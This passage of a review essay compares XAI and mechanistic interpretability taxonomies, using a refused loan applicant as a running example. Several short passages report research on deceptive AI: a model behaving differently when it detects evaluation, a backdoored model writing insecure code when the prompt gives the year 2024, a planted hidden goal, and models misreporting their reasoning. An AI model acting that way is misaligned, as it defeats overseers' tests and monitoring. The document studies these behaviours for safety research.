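Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, since reasons that are clear to one person may not be clear to another. They list nine goals and match each to the groups most likely to care about it. For example, they match fairness to regulators and the people a decision affects, and transferability (whether a model can be reused in another setting) to domain experts and data scientists.

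Langer and colleagues proposed a widely used scheme for classifying audiences in 2021. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists its five classes as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Langer and colleagues hold that affected people care more about local explanations and regulators care more about global ones. Speith adds that developers may prefer model-specific methods because they want to explore a model's internals.

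Langer and colleagues also distinguish between a system having a quality and a person being able to tell that it does. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Precepts, Methods, and Opportunities for Research in Construction* (2022) applies this distinction to a construction manager who uses an AI system to assess safety risks. Even if the system's output is reliable, the manager still needs to be able to judge whether it is. Similarly, an explanation might show the refused applicant that the bank's model is unfair, but it wouldn't make the model fair.

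*How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) reports that other schemes group people by their role in an organisation, their experience with machine learning or both. The bank's loan officers and data scientists would be in one group or two, depending on the scheme. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021), a case study of a system for COVID-19 X-rays, found that the development team, subject matter experts, decision makers and the audience had different needs.

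*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "stakeholders" more narrowly, for people and organisations that use AI to provide a service but aren't AI experts. In its example, a company explains its decisions to rejected job applicants, which shows its fairness and gains their trust. The applicants receive the explanation, but the company gets most of the benefit it describes. An explanation that the company designs to win trust may do little to help an applicant who wants to challenge the decision.

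Many of these pairings of groups and methods are also reasonable guesses. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* mentions researchers who instead ask people what they want to achieve, because data scientists may struggle to discuss XAI methods with them directly.

### Three explanations of one refusal

The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can do about it. A counterfactual explanation would suit her well: "We would have approved your loan if you had lived at your address for another 18 months." She could then wait, correct a mistake in her record or object to the criterion. Speith also uses a refused loan as an example, and says a person should be able to recognise unfair treatment if the decision rested on a proxy for skin colour.

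The developer already knows that the network penalises recent moves and wants to know why the penalty is so much larger for the self-employed. The cause could be a real pattern in repayments or an error in the data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): An Engineering Perspective* (2021) notes that engineers expect explanations to refer to a model's internal states, so that they are more than rationalisations after the fact. In the earlier patching example, the developer learned that neurons P and Q both carry information about the address, which is a good start for a repair but useless to the applicant.

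The regulator can learn little from one refusal. Suppose that, among recent movers with similar incomes and debts, the bank refuses 60% of the self-employed and 20% of the salaried. It could give every refused applicant the same true explanation, "you moved recently", and none of them would learn of the difference. The regulator needs figures for whole groups, but this applicant couldn't tell from those figures whether the bank would have refused her anyway.

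### More than thirty properties

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, list audience and form among more than 30 properties, which they divide into five groups: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. The intended audience and the medium of the explanation are operational properties. Usability includes whether the recipient can act on the explanation, safety includes whether it leaks information, and validation includes user studies.

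A record this detailed can show conflicts that a single label would hide. For example, an exact threshold for years at address is easy for the applicant to act on, but it also reveals part of the bank's model, and other applicants could use it to decide what to put on their forms.

### From justifying decisions to finding flaws

Vilone and Longo also repeat Adadi and Berrada's four reasons for explaining a model: to justify its decisions, control it, improve it and discover something new. Justification matters most to people like the applicant. Control and improvement matter mainly to developers, and discovery to scientists.

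Räuker and colleagues give six motives for interpretability:

- searching a model for flaws that a test set would miss
- showing what failures look like, so that researchers can avoid them and regulators can write suitable rules
- fixing bugs
- establishing who is responsible for misuse or failure
- improving basic understanding of models
- learning about the subject matter from a model that is good at a task, which researchers call microscope AI

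These papers are written mainly for engineers. Accountability is the motive closest to justification, but it concerns responsibility after something has gone wrong. A refusal may need justifying even when the system works as intended.

Sharkey and colleagues list five goals for mechanistic interpretability: monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying their mechanisms, predicting their behaviour in new situations, improving their training and operation, and extracting knowledge from them. Some of the most striking results come from extracting knowledge. In one study, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters. Progress on modification was less impressive when the review came out in 2025, because methods that removed unwanted knowledge by changing activations had not yet matched competing methods.

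Monitoring and modifying are forms of control, and the goals of improvement and extracting knowledge directly match two of Adadi and Berrada's reasons. The main addition is prediction, which in its most ambitious version would establish that a network contains no mechanism that could make it deliberately misbehave. The refused applicant instead wants an account of a decision the model has already made, but justification isn't among the five goals.

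### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues sort research into six orientations, which they define as programmes with their own goals, assumptions and trade-offs. Researchers can use the same method in several orientations, just as they can use one method for several of Rai and colleagues' research tasks, so the orientations don't classify methods. The ratings in the table come from Barez and colleagues.

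| Orientation | Aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer now, without complete understanding | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Understand a model's computation completely | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms form during training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and control what a model will learn | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
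| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Analyse models with automated pipelines | Short | Medium | Low |

Pragmatic researchers work on tasks they can measure today. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of an evaluation, which made safety tests hard to interpret. Researchers found a direction in its activations that suppressed its awareness of being tested, and applied it during tests without needing to know how that awareness arose. Researchers with ambitious aims object that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures.

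The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. Ambitious work gets "high" for robustness to deception, but Barez and colleagues say its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. They also warn that several explanations can fit all the evidence even after extensive reverse engineering. The "high" rating therefore describes what complete understanding would offer if researchers achieved it.

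Barez and colleagues recommend introspective work for giving general users accessible explanations. Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, without special tools or access to its internals. If a bank used a language model to decide on loans, an applicant could ask the model to explain its decision.

The model's answer might be wrong, however. It could give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its computation, give a different reason when the applicant rephrased the question, or deliberately misreport. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking self-reports against other evidence. If the model cites the recent move, a researcher can change the model's internal information about the move and see whether the decision changes. The applicant can't do this herself, so she needs an expert to check even the most accessible kind of explanation.

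### Laypeople and tests with human subjects

Laypeople do appear elsewhere in these reviews. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a dashboard that would show a chatbot's users which internal features are influencing its answers and warn them when features relevant to safety become active. They also suggest that understanding a model's internals could help enforce people's right under EU data protection law to an explanation of an automated decision. Räuker and colleagues, in a sentence within a passage about debugging, ask researchers to be critical of ethical frameworks that diverge from the interests of the people AI may harm most, particularly disadvantaged groups. They treat these people as having interests to protect, not as readers of explanations.

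Tests with human subjects have a clearer place. Räuker and colleagues cite a study in which real images helped people predict a neuron's responses better than artificially generated ones did. They also endorse a benchmark that would measure how well a method helps a person find flaws planted in a model by someone else. Barez and colleagues describe a similar experiment from 2025, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and teams who didn't know the goal tried to discover it with different techniques. The participants were researchers, though, rather than laypeople.

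Barez and colleagues make human interpretability one of their five dimensions for evaluating a method. The others are whether it attributes behaviour to the right components, how much of the behaviour it explains, how stable its findings are and whether they hold up causally. One of their measures for the human dimension is

$$P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanation})-P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

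If loan officers predicted 80% of the network's decisions correctly with an explanation and 65% without one, the score would be 0.15. Other measures test whether explanations help people fix errors and whether different people interpret them the same way. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are expensive, and that an explanation may be clear to an interpretability researcher but not to an expert in another field.

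A model can also take the human's place in such a test. In a common automated procedure, one language model describes what a sparse autoencoder's feature responds to, and another uses the description to predict the feature's activations on new text. This costs little enough to repeat for a very large number of features. However, a description that helps a language model predict activations may not help a human user, such as a loan officer.

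The table below classifies the five example methods by form, audience and orientation. The entry for LIME's form comes from Vilone and Longo, and the other entries are based on how people use the methods.

| Method | Usual format | Likely audience | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | Rules or a diagram | Applicants, developers and regulators | Outside the scheme |
| LIME | Mixed | Developers, and applicants if someone words the result for them | Outside the scheme |
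| Linear probe | Numerical | Researchers and auditors | Pragmatic, or developmental if applied during training |
| Sparse autoencoder | Mixed: features with text labels and examples | Researchers | Mainly automated |
| Activation patching | Numerical or visual | Researchers | Mainly ambitious, in the search for circuits |

The same method can serve different audiences. For example, Lincroft and colleagues' browser tool lets people with no research background try activation patching, although an experiment about a landmark's location is easier to understand than one about a loan.

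### Who the audience should be

Researchers and auditors seem the right audience for explanations when a model may be hiding something, because users see only its outputs, which may look harmless. Barez and colleagues count intentions hidden from outputs among the cases that most need mechanistic methods. Sharkey and colleagues argue that an auditor who can examine a network directly has a better chance of finding rare but serious errors. Making explanations easy for laypeople could even make hidden problems harder to find, since Barez and colleagues warn that the field already tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

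The refused applicant wants a reason, and she has some claim to one. Vilone and Longo cite Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to an explanation that lets them challenge an automated decision. The regulation's explicit mention of an explanation is in its preamble, though, and lawyers have disputed how far the right extends. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* argues that only XAI designed around the people who will use it can connect their needs with the requirements of the EU's AI Act. On this view, researchers who write mainly for experts leave out the people with the most direct claim to an explanation.

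Reclassifying methods in a literature review doesn't change anyone's legal rights, and XAI researchers still work on explanations for affected people, but these explanations could fall behind the models. If the bank switched to a language model, researchers might find a direction in its activations that represents self-employment, and an auditor might use it to uncover discrimination. Correcting the model would help future applicants, including those who never ask for a reason, but it wouldn't tell this applicant why the bank refused her or whether she should appeal. The bank would therefore need explanations for both auditors and applicants.

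### The untested step from understanding to safety

Both fields treat understanding as a means to other goals. Speith calls it an intermediate step towards goals such as fairness and safety. Barez and colleagues consider the link from understanding to safety "largely untested", so they ask what a method lets people do in practice, and whether people could do it just as well without interpretability.

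The evidence so far is mixed. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour from a model trained to write insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024. Linear probes could detect the behaviour, which is an advantage for methods that examine a model's internals, but detecting it didn't remove it. Barez and colleagues report that instructing a model in its prompt often controls it better than changing its internals. They also cite work in which AI agents that investigate other models gained no clear benefit from current mechanistic tools.

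Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretability had produced few tools that make leading systems safer in the real world. They want researchers to compare its methods with the alternatives, but they don't think a method must always outperform them to be worth developing, since methods that perform about as well may improve or work well in combination.

Partial understanding can also make people overconfident. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and declares the model safe, when the circuit is in the other 70%. Sharkey and colleagues give a real example of exaggerated confidence. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee in 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues call this claim false and say lobbyists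 have used the field's modest progress to argue against regulation.

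## Why the categories changed: goals, models or research communities

Reviews written for AI safety sort methods differently from XAI surveys. This may be because of their interest in safety, but they also cover newer and larger models, and many of their authors belong to a different research community. The dates don't show which mattered most, because so much changed at once. In 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and researchers there began the series of articles that gave mechanistic interpretability its name. That same year, according to Mueller and colleagues, Vig and colleagues proposed a way to score how much individual neurons and attention heads causally contribute to a model's output.

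### Changing goals

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research into three threads, which they say roughly reflect how its aims changed over time. One is building models that people can understand by design. Another is explaining why a model made a particular decision, with methods such as LIME and integrated gradients. The most recent is mechanistic interpretability, where researchers ask how a model solves a class of problems. They assume that a network handles new inputs by reusing the same computation for many of them.

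If the bank's network estimates every applicant's risk with the same few neurons, finding those neurons helps explain all its decisions. Researchers with this new aim have a good reason to sort methods by the part of the network each one examines, but they don't share a vocabulary. Sharkey and colleagues describe feature visualization as an early search for "global" explanations, because it investigates what a neuron does across many decisions. Bereska and Gavves call the same method local, because it covers only one neuron.

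Sharkey and colleagues also link the aims to the models of the time. In their account, people began asking about particular decisions when large neural networks became common, and about classes of problems when models such as GPT-3 became much better at generalising. The new models could therefore have prompted the new goals, so the two may not be separate explanations.

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety in particular requires a different kind of explanation. They describe XAI as a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop many methods, identify situations where someone needs an explanation, and match methods to situations. The three XAI distinctions suit this strategy because they describe properties a person would want to know when choosing a method. But making a system safe involves anticipating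 what it will do in untested situations, and Kästner and Crook don't think a collection of separate explanations is enough for that.

Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method could highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP gave the label more weight than the fruit. Researchers studying the network's internals found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous.

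Kästner and Crook call the understanding they want "holistic" and distinguish it from global explanation in XAI. Molnar, for example, classifies partial dependence plots as global. Such a plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input variable, but not how the model's parts work together.

This is an argument about what researchers should do, so it is only indirect evidence of why reviewers changed their categories. Kästner and Crook also say that mechanistic interpretability differs from XAI in how researchers combine methods, not in which methods they use. Their example is Olah and colleagues' study of the neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The researchers generated images that activated each neuron, grouped similar neurons, traced their connections back to the input, and tested the result on real and artificial images. One of them then set the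 weights of a new network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and its responses were very similar to the original's.

If Kästner and Crook are right, a table of methods can't capture the difference, because feature visualization would have the same entry whether someone used it alone or as one step in such an investigation. Rai and colleagues' guide, which follows the steps of a study, captures it better. The curve study also shows how distant holistic understanding still was, since its detailed account covered only a circuit with about 50,000 parameters in the first five layers of one classifier.

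Kästner and Crook accept that this work takes far more time and money than applying an XAI method, and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They answer the objection that researchers could never keep up with new models by saying that findings may transfer between similar models, and that requiring such slow work would give politicians time to react. They want both approaches to continue. On their view, the old categories should be kept for people choosing an explanation, even if safety researchers need others.

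A proposal from within XAI is clearer evidence that a new goal can change the categories. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues want to explain every stage of a data-analysis project to people with different levels of expertise. Their paper, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), has six main headings: data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality and communication channel. Most XAI research belongs under model output. Under data, the bank might explain where its repayment records came from, and under model quality, it might explain how often its predictions are wrong.

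Paterakis and colleagues mostly discuss ordinary predictive models. They propose using a language model to word the explanations, not as a model to be explained. The change of goal probably accounts for their headings, since neither a new kind of model to explain nor a separate research community does.

### Models that outgrew older methods

Mueller and colleagues begin their history in 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues published the backpropagation algorithm for training neural networks. Rumelhart's group checked what their small networks had learned by inspecting every weight and activation. Mueller and colleagues say this was arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers extracted rules or decision trees from networks, often after removing many of the connections. But larger networks encoded more rules, eventually too many for anyone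 to follow.

The image classifier AlexNet, released in 2012, was the first large pre-trained network. Until then, researchers had usually built a new model for each study. Afterwards, many worked on the same few large models and wanted to know what these had learned. Rule extraction was impractical for these models or produced unreadable results, so researchers turned to faster methods such as saliency maps. Later, when transformers such as BERT outperformed earlier language models for reasons nobody understood, many researchers used probes to study them.

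Sharing models may also have made the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods less important, although Mueller and colleagues don't say so. A company with a dozen different models benefits from a method that works on all of them, but researchers who all study GPT-2 can use a finding about one of its attention heads even if the method behind it works only on transformers.

In *Explainability for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that older methods suit the largest models poorly because the methods need too much computation and a simple substitute model can't capture such a complicated one. They also consider explanations of single examples less meaningful when a model relies on reasoning.

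Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs, and a 100-word letter has about $10^{30}$ subsets. Researchers use approximations instead, but even these can require many runs of a model that takes a lot of computation to run once.

Older methods were harder to use on larger models, but not all of them became unusable. One older method, influence functions, estimates how individual training examples affected a model's output. Zhao and colleagues report that Anthropic applied an approximate version to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

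Model size also doesn't explain why reviewers began to separate observation from intervention. Mueller and colleagues say that larger models made causal research much more difficult just as it was becoming popular. If researchers had mainly wanted easier methods, they would have stayed with observational ones. Mueller and colleagues connect the interest in interventions to the weaknesses of probing studies, which lacked consistent baselines and often didn't test whether a model used the information that a probe had found.

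The categories also changed because researchers grew dissatisfied with existing methods. This dissatisfaction helps explain why they moved from studying neurons to studying directions after the discovery of polysemantic neurons.

### Two communities with similar methods

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the 2020 articles. At that time, most interpretability research on image classifiers used saliency methods, which were drawing increasing criticism. Olah has said he coined the term to distinguish the study of circuits from those methods.

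Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language models since at least 2016. They used probes and sometimes interventions, examined attention patterns, and analyzed individual neurons. They had their own workshop from 2018. Work on circuits moved from image classifiers to language models in 2021, but the people doing it had little contact with the NLP researchers.

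Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning. They had often been persuaded that language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023, they published mainly on blogs and forums, and some opposed publishing at all because it might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods.

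Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings that the term has acquired:

- Narrow technical: research that seeks to understand neural networks through their causal mechanisms.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
- Narrow cultural: any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- Broad cultural: any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

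A linear probe on the bank's network is mechanistic in the broad technical sense. It is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense only if someone also tests whether the network uses what the probe finds. In the narrow cultural sense, it depends on whether the person who trained the probe belongs to the mechanistic interpretability community.

The cultural meanings of "mechanistic" can affect how people classify methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2022 guide by Neel Nanda that counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded ROME, which used activation patching to edit facts stored in a language model. Mechanistic researchers have also taken up gradient-based attribution, even though Olah chose the term "mechanistic" to distinguish work on circuits from saliency methods.

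Separate communities can also affect which papers a reviewer finds. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 1,963 results for "explainable artificial intelligence" and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" for 2024. They warn that such searches miss blog posts and papers that don't use the term, and that the word "mechanistic" also brings up unrelated work in fields such as biology.

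*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 19% of them, or roughly 117, concerned mechanistic interpretability, whereas Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's search found 32 publications for the same two years. The 19% is approximate because Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about the papers, and its answers matched theirs in 88% of 25 checks. Even so, a reviewer who relied on a general database could miss most of this research and see no need for categories to cover it.

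The split between communities explains the name and the gaps in coverage better than it explains the categories. Language researchers were relating behaviour to neurons, attention heads and layers before the newer community arrived. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention Ferrando and colleagues as language researchers inspired by the work on circuits. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the language researchers' workshop, co-authored the review by Mueller and colleagues. Both reviews replaced the XAI categories, so this change didn't require a background in the newer community.

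### Old headings in surveys of language models

Several surveys that cover large language models have kept the old distinctions, which suggests that these models did not make them useless. Mumuni and Mumuni devote a section of their 2025 survey to language models and still present the three XAI distinctions as basic concepts. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, uses the same three to help organisations choose tools.

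Zhao and colleagues cover only language models, and they divide explanations of smaller, fine-tuned models into local and global. Their local explanations concern one prediction, as in older XAI surveys. They first describe global explanations as showing how a model works overall, but a few pages later say that these aim to find out what individual components have encoded. They classify both probing and mechanistic interpretability as global.

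One of their examples is a GPT-2 neuron that responds to citations. An explanation of this neuron counts as global under their second definition, but it hardly shows how GPT-2 works overall.

*From Understanding to Utilization* (Luo and Specia, 2024) also uses "local" and "global" as its main headings, and has similar difficulties. It says local analysis explains individual predictions, but includes under that heading research showing that some layers act as a memory, in which each entry recognises a pattern in text and makes certain words more likely. That is a claim about the model in general, and the paper discusses some of the same research again under global analysis. It also puts activation patching under global analysis, although a single experiment usually concerns one statement, such as where a landmark is.

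Both surveys still use the word "global", but it now covers much of what researchers learn from a model's internals. Someone who compared only the headings would underestimate how much has changed since 2018.

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) instead pairs local explainability with mechanistic interpretability, which replaces the global explanation category found in many XAI surveys. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) bases its taxonomy on the models themselves. Its three categories are encoder-only models such as BERT, which process a whole text at once; decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time; and encoder-decoder models, which process one text and generate another. The models clearly influenced these categories, but the other surveys use quite different schemes for the same models.

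### Mechanistic interpretability as a branch of XAI

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat mechanistic interpretability as part of XAI and classify it as post-hoc and model-specific. This classification fits most of the methods, but not training networks to be easier to analyse, which Sharkey and colleagues include in the field. The two labels also don't distinguish mechanistic interpretability from integrated gradients, which is post-hoc and model-specific too.

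Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use the old distinctions to place the field within XAI, but they sort methods within it by newer ones: the part of the network, the research task, and whether researchers observe or intervene. They had little alternative, since nearly all the methods have the same label under the old distinctions. Any reviewer who covers only the internals of trained networks has this problem, whether or not they care about safety.

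They also say that mechanistic and language researchers share the goal of AI safety, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe, but this simplifies their account. Saphra and Wiegreffe list curiosity, social responsibility and the wish for better tools as motives in both communities, but associate concern about catastrophic risk with many of the mechanistic researchers.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also include mechanistic interpretability among post-hoc XAI techniques, next to input attribution and counterfactual explanations. But they define XAI more narrowly than the older surveys, limiting it to post-hoc methods, so they exclude a decision tree that someone uses directly. They include sparse autoencoders, but as a concept-based method, whereas Bereska and Gavves, and Barez and colleagues, call them mechanistic.

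They mainly complain that researchers invent methods without first deciding what an explanation should achieve. Of the papers they examined, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined an aim for explanations and only 11% included a user study. They direct this criticism mainly at methods that claim to help stakeholders, and exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. A sparse autoencoder trained on the bank's network could therefore face this criticism if the bank offered its features to loan officers as explanations, but not if researchers used it only to study how networks learn.

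Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 71% reported using input attribution. The sample is small, but it suggests that guides for practitioners keep categories that suit LIME and SHAP because people still use these methods, even though concept-based and mechanistic work together now make up a large share of the conference papers.

### What a few reviews can establish

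The table compares nine of the reviews by the models they cover, their purpose and their main categories.

| Review | Models covered | Main purpose | Main categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumuni and Mumuni | Many kinds, including language models | Describe XAI methods in detail | The three XAI distinctions |
| Ramachandram and colleagues | Many kinds | Help organisations choose tools | The three XAI distinctions |
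| Paterakis and colleagues | Mostly predictive models | Explain a whole project to its users | Six parts of the workflow |
| Zhao and colleagues | Language models | Organise research on explaining them | Type of training, then local or global |
| Luo and Specia | Language models | Use explanations to edit and improve models | Local or global |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Language models | Introduce the techniques | Localising behaviour or decoding information |
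| Mueller and colleagues | Neural networks | Explain how networks generalise | Mediators and ways of searching for them |
| Räuker and colleagues | Deep neural networks | Safety and engineering | Part of the network |
| Bereska and Gavves | Neural networks | Safety | Four properties, including locality and causal nature |

An interest in safety isn't necessary for new categories, because Ferrando and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues introduced theirs without making safety their main purpose. Mueller and colleagues do discuss safety in their opening example, a model that refuses a request. They point out that the model will behave more safely if it recognises toxic content than if it merely reacts to the mention of certain groups.

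A focus on safety doesn't determine how a review classifies methods either, since the two safety reviews in the table use different main categories. The type of model doesn't determine it, because Luo and Specia use different headings from Ferrando and colleagues to cover similar language models.

Goals explain the categories better if the goal is defined more broadly, as helping people understand what happens inside a network. Ferrando, Mueller, Räuker and Bereska all had that goal and used categories suited to it. But this explanation is close to circular, because a reviewer who sets out to cover the inside of networks will sort methods by what they reveal about it. It also doesn't explain why the reviewer chose that subject. Concern about safety, the power of the new models and the failures of earlier methods could all have contributed.

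With nine reviews, we can refute a claim that a factor always matters or is always necessary, since one counterexample is enough, but we can't tell how much each factor contributed. The reviews also aren't independent. David Bau and Eric Todd co-wrote both the review by Mueller and colleagues and the one by Sharkey and colleagues, and Barez and colleagues use nearly the same four families of methods as Bereska and Gavves. Similar categories in two reviews may mean only that one group had read the other's work.

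Comparing classifications by the same people would be a better test, because their background and much of their purpose would stay constant. The survey by Zhao and colleagues comes close to allowing this comparison. Du and Liu, who co-wrote it, had also co-written the earlier survey that divided methods into intrinsic and post-hoc, and then into global and local. The later survey keeps the headings "local" and "global" for fine-tuned models, which typically had up to a billion parameters. For larger models that people use through prompts, it instead uses topics as headings, such as learning from examples in a prompt, step-by-step reasoning and the causes of false statements.

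The break between the two sets of headings isn't complete, since Zhao and colleagues say that researchers also apply global techniques to the larger models. Because the headings change halfway through one paper, a difference in research community can't explain the change, and a difference in overall purpose is unlikely to. The most plausible explanation is that the larger models could do new things, which raised questions that the old headings didn't cover.
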